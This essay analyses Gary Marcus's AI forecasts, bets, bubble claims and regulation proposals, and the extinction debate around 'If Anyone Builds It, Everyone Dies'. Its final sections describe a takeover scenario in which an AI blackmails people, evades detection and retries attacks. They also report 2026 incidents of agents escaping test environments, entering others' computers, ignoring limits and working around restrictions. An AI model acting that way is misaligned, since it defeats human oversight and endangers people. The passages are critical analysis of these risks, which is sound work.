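That was soon out of date for proofs. A week later, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude had put the whole proof into the language Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages and relies on many earlier results. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher did the work in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents, directed by its staff, had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents took 24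 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

This may not cover "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the structure of the task, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote that softens it. The judges would give the AI 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it must convert all of them. The papers may quote only results that formal libraries already contain or that a limited amount of extra reading can supply. Fermat and the classification are much harder because they are longer and build on more earlier work. But the companies picked them, and two successes on famous theorems don't show that an AI could convert every paper someone else picks. An AI would probably pass such a trial today, but one badly written paper could make it fail, and nobody has announced a result.

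Results since September also bear on the task of making "Nobel-caliber" discoveries with little or no human involvement. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof for months, so the faster 3-SAT algorithm, whose core a Claude model found alone, is the better candidate, though the judges would have to accept theoretical computer science as science. In 2025, Litt bet against AI producing number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years, and he had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

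There is less evidence on novels and films. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task at the end of 2025. Films are harder because models process images less well than text, as Kelly and colleagues' results on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest, and because the task includes recognizing when to laugh. A fair test would use films and novels released after the model's training, with questions from people who had watched or read them.

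For code, the outcome depends on the "bug-free" requirement, which few human programmers meet at 10,000 lines. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it. This is evidence against the agents' reliability. A long Lean proof is also code, and the checker shows that its logic is valid, but ordinary software rarely has a specification that exact.

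Two more tasks are to write legal briefs without invented cases and newspaper-quality obituaries without obvious hallucinations. A program that looks up every citation would catch most invented cases, and could easily be built in ten person-weeks. Marcus seems to be grading the products people can buy, whereas the bet is about what is feasible. The games task requires a system to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, so a high score on a familiar game wouldn't count.

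That leaves Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and here Marcus looks safest. If AI misses both, Brundage needs all eight of the others.

Robots aren't close to cooking either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot was close to even 1% as productive as a person. But the 2022 offer required only three of the five tasks, and one general model might handle the other four, which involve films, novels, code and proofs. Forecasters on Metaculus have given a 96% chance that AI will do more than two of the five before 2030. Marcus is more likely to be wrong on the bet he offered Musk, who ignored it, than on the one Brundage accepted.

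### The yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes predictions each year and grades the old ones. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he called his core forecasts for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, the OpenAI reasoning model announced that December. The exception is important because reasoning models were the year's main advance. He also admitted that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared, that he had overstated the general disillusionment, and that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI another huge round of funding.

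A strict marking of the 25 predictions for 2025 gives this:

| Verdict | Number | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | No AGI; no system solves more than four Brundage tasks; little profit from models; little US regulation; safety institutes lack power to stop a model; agents overhyped and unreliable; no capable humanoid robots; radiologists keep their jobs; driverless cars in few cities; copyright suits continue; under 10% of workers replaced; no leap worthy of the name GPT-5 |
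| Wrong | 1 | Valuations of AI companies start to fall |
| Too vague or mixed | 11 | Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors "continue to haunt" AI (three entries); OpenAI previews products early; power use a major problem; no technical moat, and Europe catches up; few firms adopt o3 widely; companies adopt AI cautiously; Sora has trouble with physics; neurosymbolic AI more prominent; a large AI-assisted cyberattack |
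| Not scored | 1 | An entry that only points to three earlier predictions |

Marcus assessed only the 17 predictions he had labelled "high confidence", and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted 16 as correct. None was clearly wrong, but five were too vague to fail. For example, the prediction that hallucinations would "haunt" AI holds as long as any occur. Some of the predictions he counted as correct are also debatable. Agents were unreliable at general office work, and Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But coding agents did much better, and programming is too broad to count as the "very narrow" exception Marcus had allowed for.

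Most of Marcus's correct predictions were also that something dramatic wouldn't happen within twelve months, which is usually a safe bet. They were worth making in 2025 because well-known people were predicting the opposite. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five high-profile forecasts and marked four as missed, all four too optimistic about AI.

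But that doesn't mean sceptics predicted AI's progress better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, first put measured progress at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and later at about 75%, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. So the boldest forecasters did expect progress to be too fast, as Marcus said, but they were off by less than his lists suggest.

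His predictions for 2026 have done worse so far. He was right that humanoid home robots would remain mostly demonstrations and, judging by the tasks he set, that AGI wouldn't arrive. He expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections, and investors did worry in November that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. His forecast that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would "escalate" is too vague to judge. He was clearly wrong that 2025 would go down as the year of the "peak bubble", since the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, set a record in October 2026.

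Marcus has argued since 2016 that driverless cars can learn common situations from plentiful data, but that there are endless kinds of rare situations, such as a hand-lettered sign or a jet parked on an airfield, with few examples of each. In the 2022 letter he guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, that year or the next, and it didn't. He also predicted that in 2025 cars without a human minder would run only in a modest number of cities, mainly in good weather, and this proved correct.

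Marcus concedes much more in his forecast for 2029. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his prediction that driverless taxi rides will be common but available in under half of the world's cities of more than 100,000 people. He would be right even if they ran in a third of those cities, which would be a major success for a technology he had called badly stuck.

### From "Dud" to "Game over"

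Marcus began warning about the economics of generative AI in August 2023 with the post "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?" He argues that every company trains similar models on similar data, so none can keep a technical lead (a "moat", in business jargon). They must then compete on price, which leaves little profit. Eventually investors notice and the market falls, though any of these steps could happen without leading to the next. He repeated this argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November 2026.

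Marcus's prediction that no company would hold a lasting lead has mostly come true. OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, but in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Yet the same few companies keep trading first place, so something protects them from newcomers, though it may only be money.

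Marcus points out that prices are lower than in 2023. They could have fallen because of a price war or because the models became cheaper to run. Only shrinking margins would show that competition was responsible, and he gives no figures for margins.

The evidence supports Marcus's claim that AI profits are scarce. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic has had one profitable quarter, which Marcus attributes to subsidies. In *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, he compared its nearly $900 billion of future commitments with a planned valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The economist Dean Baker made a similar complaint in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*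 (2026), mocking a Financial Times calculator that valued Anthropic from its revenue without including its costs.

Still, "dud" is the wrong word for a product whose sales nearly tripled in a year. OpenAI's revenue then stalled at an annual rate of about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two flat months are a warning, though OpenAI disputes this account.

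Marcus thought Nvidia would be the weak point in a crash. The chipmaker had been financing companies that bought its chips, so its sales depended partly on its own money. When Nvidia changed its chief executive that autumn, Marcus expected the new one to lend less, which would leave the weaker customers unable to pay. On 16 November he published *Game over, man?*, subtitled "Sure looks like the bubble has finally popped".

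The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed at 24,315, about 12% below its October record. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Marcus had called Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025, and Oracle's shares had fallen around 61% since then, which made it an excellent call on one company. But on 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, only half a percent lower than a month before. This is a serious correction and may get worse, but so far it isn't the collapse he announced.

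Anthropic's shares have done better than Marcus predicted. Three days before "Game over, man?" he wrote that the company had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, and a 17% rise that day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

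Two weeks of trading is too short to establish what Anthropic is worth, and a company's shares can climb for years while it loses money. That also makes it hard to time the market using the thesis. Marcus concedes that inflated valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, and an investor who sold in August 2023 would have missed three years of gains despite being right about the profits.

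### Moving the goalposts

Critics accuse Marcus of raising the bar each time AI gets near it, and they can cite changes in his terms. In May 2022, AI had to do three of five tasks to beat him. In June 2024, he added to the old letter that a single system had to do all three. By that December, AI had to do eight of ten tasks. The terms class four of the ten as feats at the limit of human ability, so AI would have to do at least two of those.

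Marcus can fairly answer most of this criticism. He marked the 2024 addition as a later clarification, nobody had taken the bet, and a bet on *general* intelligence always implied a single system. The harder tasks came from his reply to Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, which justified a higher standard, and Brundage agreed to them.

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton published an essay on AI scepticism that was largely about Marcus. According to Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Newton divided people into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it "is fake and it sucks", and argued that the second group dwells on today's flaws and misses the progress. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that fixing one example is different from fixing a class of errors.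 He and Davis had listed such classes in 2020, including causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and he wrote that none had been "remotely robustly solved".

The distinction is sound, and it is a fair reply to people who fix a published example and claim the problem is solved. But it also turns his complaint into a forecast about whole classes of problems, and his forecast about mathematics has fared badly. Within two years AI was settling famous open problems, and Marcus was comparing the Riemann proof to Deep Blue. He can still say that the class isn't *robustly* solved because models make silly arithmetic mistakes. But he never said how few mistakes would be enough, so he can go on saying this indefinitely.

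Newton was less fair about the rest. Marcus has repeatedly said that AGI will come, but not soon, and that AI's unreliability can make it dangerous. Riley, a sceptic himself, looked at several groups of sceptics and found none that thought AI was fake.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus in July 2026 for making testable forecasts, though he thought they had turned out poorly. His criticism seems right about the tasks for 2029 but too harsh on the one-year lists, on which Marcus comfortably beat Musk.

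## The case for regulation and the quarrel over extinction risk

Marcus spends much of the newsletter on what LLMs can't do, but he also wants governments to restrain them, because he thinks a weak system becomes dangerous once people give it power. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the trouble with today's machines is that they are "too unreliable", not that they are "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power to affect the world. If a chatbot misreads a request, it gives a bad answer, but an AI agent, which is an LLM that carries out tasks with software tools, can delete your files.

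In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus listed harms including deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, a wave of hacking, and the copying of artists' and writers' work. He added that the damage to jobs had been smaller than some people expected.

Unreliability explains only part of that list. A more dependable model would be more useful to someone making deepfakes or phishing emails. The copying comes from how companies gather their training data, and perfect reliability wouldn't change it. So the case for regulation doesn't depend on whether Marcus is right that deep learning has hit a wall, and some of it gets stronger as models improve.

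### How the review would work

Marcus made his first big proposal in April 2023 with Anka Reuel, an AI governance researcher at Stanford. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* called for a global, neutral, non-profit body. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they had two models in mind, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The first has the right to inspect nuclear sites, while the second is milder and advises states. The nuclear model fits AI only in part, because inspectors can measure uranium and could count the chips in a data centre, but anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them.

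On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records Marcus's three:

- a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines
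- a nimble agency that monitors AI after release and can call products back
- research funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing, so that money goes to trustworthy models and not just bigger ones

"I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one," Kennedy said of the first.

Marcus gave the details a month later in his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). A company that wanted to release a system widely would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would check for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and licences and watermarks would help people trace harm to the company responsible.

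He also wanted companies to use copyrighted work only if its owner had opted in. After a transition of perhaps three years, any system that couldn't identify and pay its sources could no longer legally use such work.

The monitoring agency gets less attention than the review, but the review wouldn't work well without it. If testers run n independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

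3/n.

Testers need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day. The trials must also resemble what people will do with the product, which is hard to know before release. As an example, Marcus told the senators that within weeks of OpenAI adding plugins to ChatGPT, outsiders had built Auto-GPT, a program that let a model use the internet and access source code. He said it frightened him.

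Montgomery made the best argument against the FDA comparison. A trial can test whether a drug works for its stated use, but an LLM has no single use, so IBM wanted rules for risky applications, enforced by the agencies that already cover them. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and Senator Chris Coons pointed out that the existing agencies lack money and legal powers. The two approaches can be combined, and Marcus came close to doing so in his replies, since his national agency would coordinate the existing ones and look for gaps.

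His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) turned these proposals into a programme for the general public. In it, he adds data rights, privacy, AI literacy and several layers of oversight, and urges citizens to pressure politicians who won't act unprompted.

### From the pause letter to the boycott

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and three colleagues objected that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds advertised the technology its signers said they feared. They thought it drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. Marcus worries about most of the same things, but he was willing to sign alongside people whose reasons he didn't share.

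Two months later, however, Marcus declined to sign a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman had signed it, and CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes Marcus asking why anyone who believed in such a risk was working on AI at all.

California came closest to passing the kind of law Marcus wanted. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Marcus supported it but thought it far from sufficient. It would not have required companies to get a regulator's approval before release, so it was much weaker than the review he had described to the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because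 it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

The debate then turned to whether states could regulate AI at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Marcus opposed, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Critics of the patchwork of state rules do have a point. In May 2026 Marcus co-wrote a commentary, listed by Fortune, under a headline complaining that the country had 1,200 AI bills but no good way to test them. By about June he was writing about "preflight checks" for AI.

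On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause AI development and ban systems that match human cognitive performance. Marcus opposed it the same day in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but not a permanent ban that only the United States observed.

Six days later he called for a public boycott of generative AI. He was responding to a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. (Alignment means getting AI to act in line with human values.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Marcus thought the number too high but took the admission seriously. He also wrote that he had lost faith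 in the government because nothing substantial had come to a vote since his testimony.

The boycott would end when the laboratories "get their house in order". Until then they should stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions, and stop giving it internet access. Unlike Marcus's bet with Brundage, which had ten tasks and a panel of judges, the boycott sets no acceptable error rate, test or judge, so a laboratory that wanted to comply couldn't tell how much improvement would be enough.

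The post suggests making "determinism the central mission" as a technical solution. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Marcus notes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own. But a search engine returns a list of links and has no means of hacking anything, so its good record is largely due to its limited abilities. Determinism doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In 2012 a faulty update to conventional trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. Marcus needs software whose behaviour people can specify and check in advance, which is harder to achieve than determinism.

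### The case against regulation

Opponents have a good argument about regulatory capture, in which the companies an agency is supposed to control end up shaping its rules. At the 2023 hearing Altman, whose company led the market, asked for a licensing agency himself. Licences suit a market leader because smaller rivals may not be able to afford them. Geoffrey Hinton, who also wants FDA-style approval, said on a podcast in October 2026 that getting a drug through the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least as much, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI could pay that, but very few start-ups could.

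Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture at the same hearing. His light rules for small releases would protect researchers, but not a small company whose product suddenly becomes popular. Public money for the reviews would help such a company more, though he told the senators that companies should pay for inspections of their training data.

Open research would suffer too. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and universities can study the model without asking a company's permission. No agency can recall those copies, so a cautious reviewer would have a reason to refuse publication. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* adds that a powerful agency could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. That power is a problem for audits of misinformation, because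 somebody has to decide what is false. Marcus counts governments' subtle influence over LLMs among the dangers, so he has reason to worry about who decides.

Trump said that the United States couldn't afford to lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind, so a review that delayed American companies for longer than that could erase the lead if China had no similar review.

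Marcus replied in the boycott post, "It is time to make a deal with China". He also quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked how sure Americans were that China would build dangerous AI regardless of what the US did. The question is fair because the argument for racing depends on the answer. But a deal would need inspection, and neither country has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Until that changes, the China argument is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker objection to a review that takes a few weeks.

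Some opponents of regulation would rely on the courts instead. The investor Joe Lonsdale argued in an interview that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, and used this as an argument against regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, shared the interview. Marcus agreed about liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) but said it was no reason to reject regulation. He's right, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and does little good when the victim can't trace the cause or the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Those are also the cases that worry people most, such as an engineered disease.

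### Whether AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, think all of this is far too mild. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human being. Developers train a model and get whatever goals the training happens to produce, rather than writing the goals in themselves. A sufficiently capable system would then reshape the world to suit those goals, and people would survive in very few of the possible results. It could kill them without hating them, as a construction company kills the ants on a building site. Once it existed, people would be too outmatched to stop it.

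Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Times Literary Supplement and agreed with a surprising amount of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him agreeing that nobody has solved alignment, that the problem is very hard, that AI might go rogue, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that governments should be more concerned. Marcus then broke the book's argument into three premises: superintelligence will come, it will inevitably seek to eliminate humanity, and people can do nothing about it except not build it. He largely accepted the first and attacked the other two.

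He argued against the second by pointing out that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz correctly answered that the book predicts indifference, not malice. The absence of malice in today's systems is weak evidence about what a much more powerful one would do if its goals left people out.

Marcus's objection to the third premise is better. In the book's story, an AI designs a biological weapon, blackmails people who get in its way and escapes detection, and Marcus complained that a string of improbable steps has very long odds. If a plan has six steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole plan works only one time in 64, or about 1.6%. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story has backup plans and doesn't need every attempt to succeed. That changes the arithmetic a great deal. With 50 independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one works is

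1 − (63/64)⁵⁰,

or about 54%. But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failed attack would warn everybody. A lot therefore depends on whether an AI could fail without anyone noticing and then try again. Marcus assumes that people would unite and fight back once they knew. Mowshowitz doubts that they would even switch off the data centres, and expects them to hand over much of the control voluntarily.

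Marcus's main argument is that humans live all over the planet and differ genetically, so even a terrible attack would leave survivors. This is a strong argument that a single plague or a nuclear war wouldn't cause extinction. Plagues tend to burn out as their victims become scarce, and they can't seek out survivors. A superintelligence could, if it had a reason to, and human survival so far is evidence only about threats that couldn't plan.

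Large numbers and a wide range also do not always protect a species from a more capable one. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions across eastern North America, and people had wiped them out by 1914. Rats, however, thrive in cities that have been trying to poison them for centuries, and humans are far better than rats at working out what is attacking them. Resilience makes humanity harder to wipe out than to defeat, but it offers less protection against an AI that slowly takes over the land and energy people depend on.

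Marcus returned to the subject on 10 September 2026 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, warned on television that humanity might not survive five more years. Marcus wrote that he had never seen anyone explain with sophistication how motive plus superintelligence would lead to complete annihilation. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that you can be sure a chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. That reply supports the claim that people would lose a conflict, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody would survive, because checkmate ends a chess game while losing a war rarely kills everyone on the losing side. Anyone who claims near-certain extinction still has to explain why defeat would leave no survivors.

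Both Marcus and the other side can favour strict rules without winning this argument. As Mowshowitz notes, a large chance that the AI would defeat humanity is reason enough not to build it, even if some people survived. In the boycott post, Marcus calls his estimate of doom low and his estimate of "dystopia" high, but gives no numbers. Josh Marshall, who discussed Marcus's views in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, asked where the insiders' percentages came from, a question that could also be asked about Marcus's "low" estimate.

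In the same September post, Marcus makes the political charge that a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the laboratories richer, because investors who hear that a technology could end the world conclude that it must be valuable. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. There is some evidence for a link between such talk and investment. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had interested many people in AGI. But investors have also seen OpenAI's sales almost triple in a year, and Marcus offers no evidence to distinguish the effect of sales from that of the warnings. Even if the warnings did enrich the laboratories, they could still be true. Marcus himself had used Hubinger's warning to promote a boycott the day before the post.

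### Shared measures and the 2026 agent incidents

The two camps want many of the same policies. Hinton takes extinction far more seriously than Marcus does, but *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton has called for the FDA-style approval Marcus recommended in 2023. Both camps would slow the race to build bigger LLMs and want an agreement that includes China.

Marcus disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares over enforcement. They want a worldwide halt, and they would have nuclear powers threaten military strikes on countries that broke it. *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in The Spectator, remarked that this might start a nuclear war that wiped out humanity before AI could. The threat makes sense if you think superintelligence means certain death, but for Marcus, who expects humanity to survive, it would be a mad risk.

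During 2026, AI agents from several laboratories broke out of test environments, got into other organizations' computers and ignored limits on what they were allowed to do. Marcus sees the agents as defective products. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, published on 10 October, he compared them to cars with bad brakes and said companies should withdraw them until the faults were fixed. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that he had warned a few days earlier that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction see the same incidents as early signs of systems that pursue a goal past the limits people set, and they expect this to get worse as the systems grow more capable.

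The details support the second reading more than the comparison with brakes suggests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most of its cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, whereas bad brakes don't look for a way around a barrier. Still, working around an obstacle to finish an assigned task is very different from wanting to take over the world, and Anthropic judged the harm minimal. Researchers could learn more by checking whether such behaviour becomes rarer or more common as models get better at following instructions. If it became rarer, that would support Marcus's view that it is a fault to be repaired.

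Marcus's remedy also would not have prevented Anthropic's cases, which happened during the company's own testing and internal use. A review before public release would have come too late, and a recall from the market would not have covered them. To catch such cases, a regulator would need authority inside the laboratory while the company is still building and testing the model.
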